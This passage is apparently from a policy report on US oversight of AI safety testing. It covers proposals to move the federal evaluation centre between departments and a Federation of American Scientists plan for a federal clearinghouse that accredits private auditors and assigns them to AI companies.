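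Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the energy, state or defence department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department has experience of national security work and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Moving the centre there might reduce the conflict but could also increase secrecy.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that the difficulty goes beyond CAISI because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.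 CAISI never had a commission's legal protection, as Burns's removal showed, so these rulings matter more for any new body Congress might create to replace it.

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies now choose their own outside evaluators, so an evaluator that reports embarrassing findings may lose its next contract. Neutral assignment would weaken the incentive to avoid such findings. Participating companies would fund the system through fees, but joining would be voluntary, and companies with serious problems to hide would have the least reason to join.

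The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration could try to influence which auditors it accredits. Having several auditors might still make it harder for one official to stop every report. Private auditors would be less suited to some of the most dangerous subjects, because they may need classified information to know which answers are correct, for example when testing whether a model can help build nuclear weapons.
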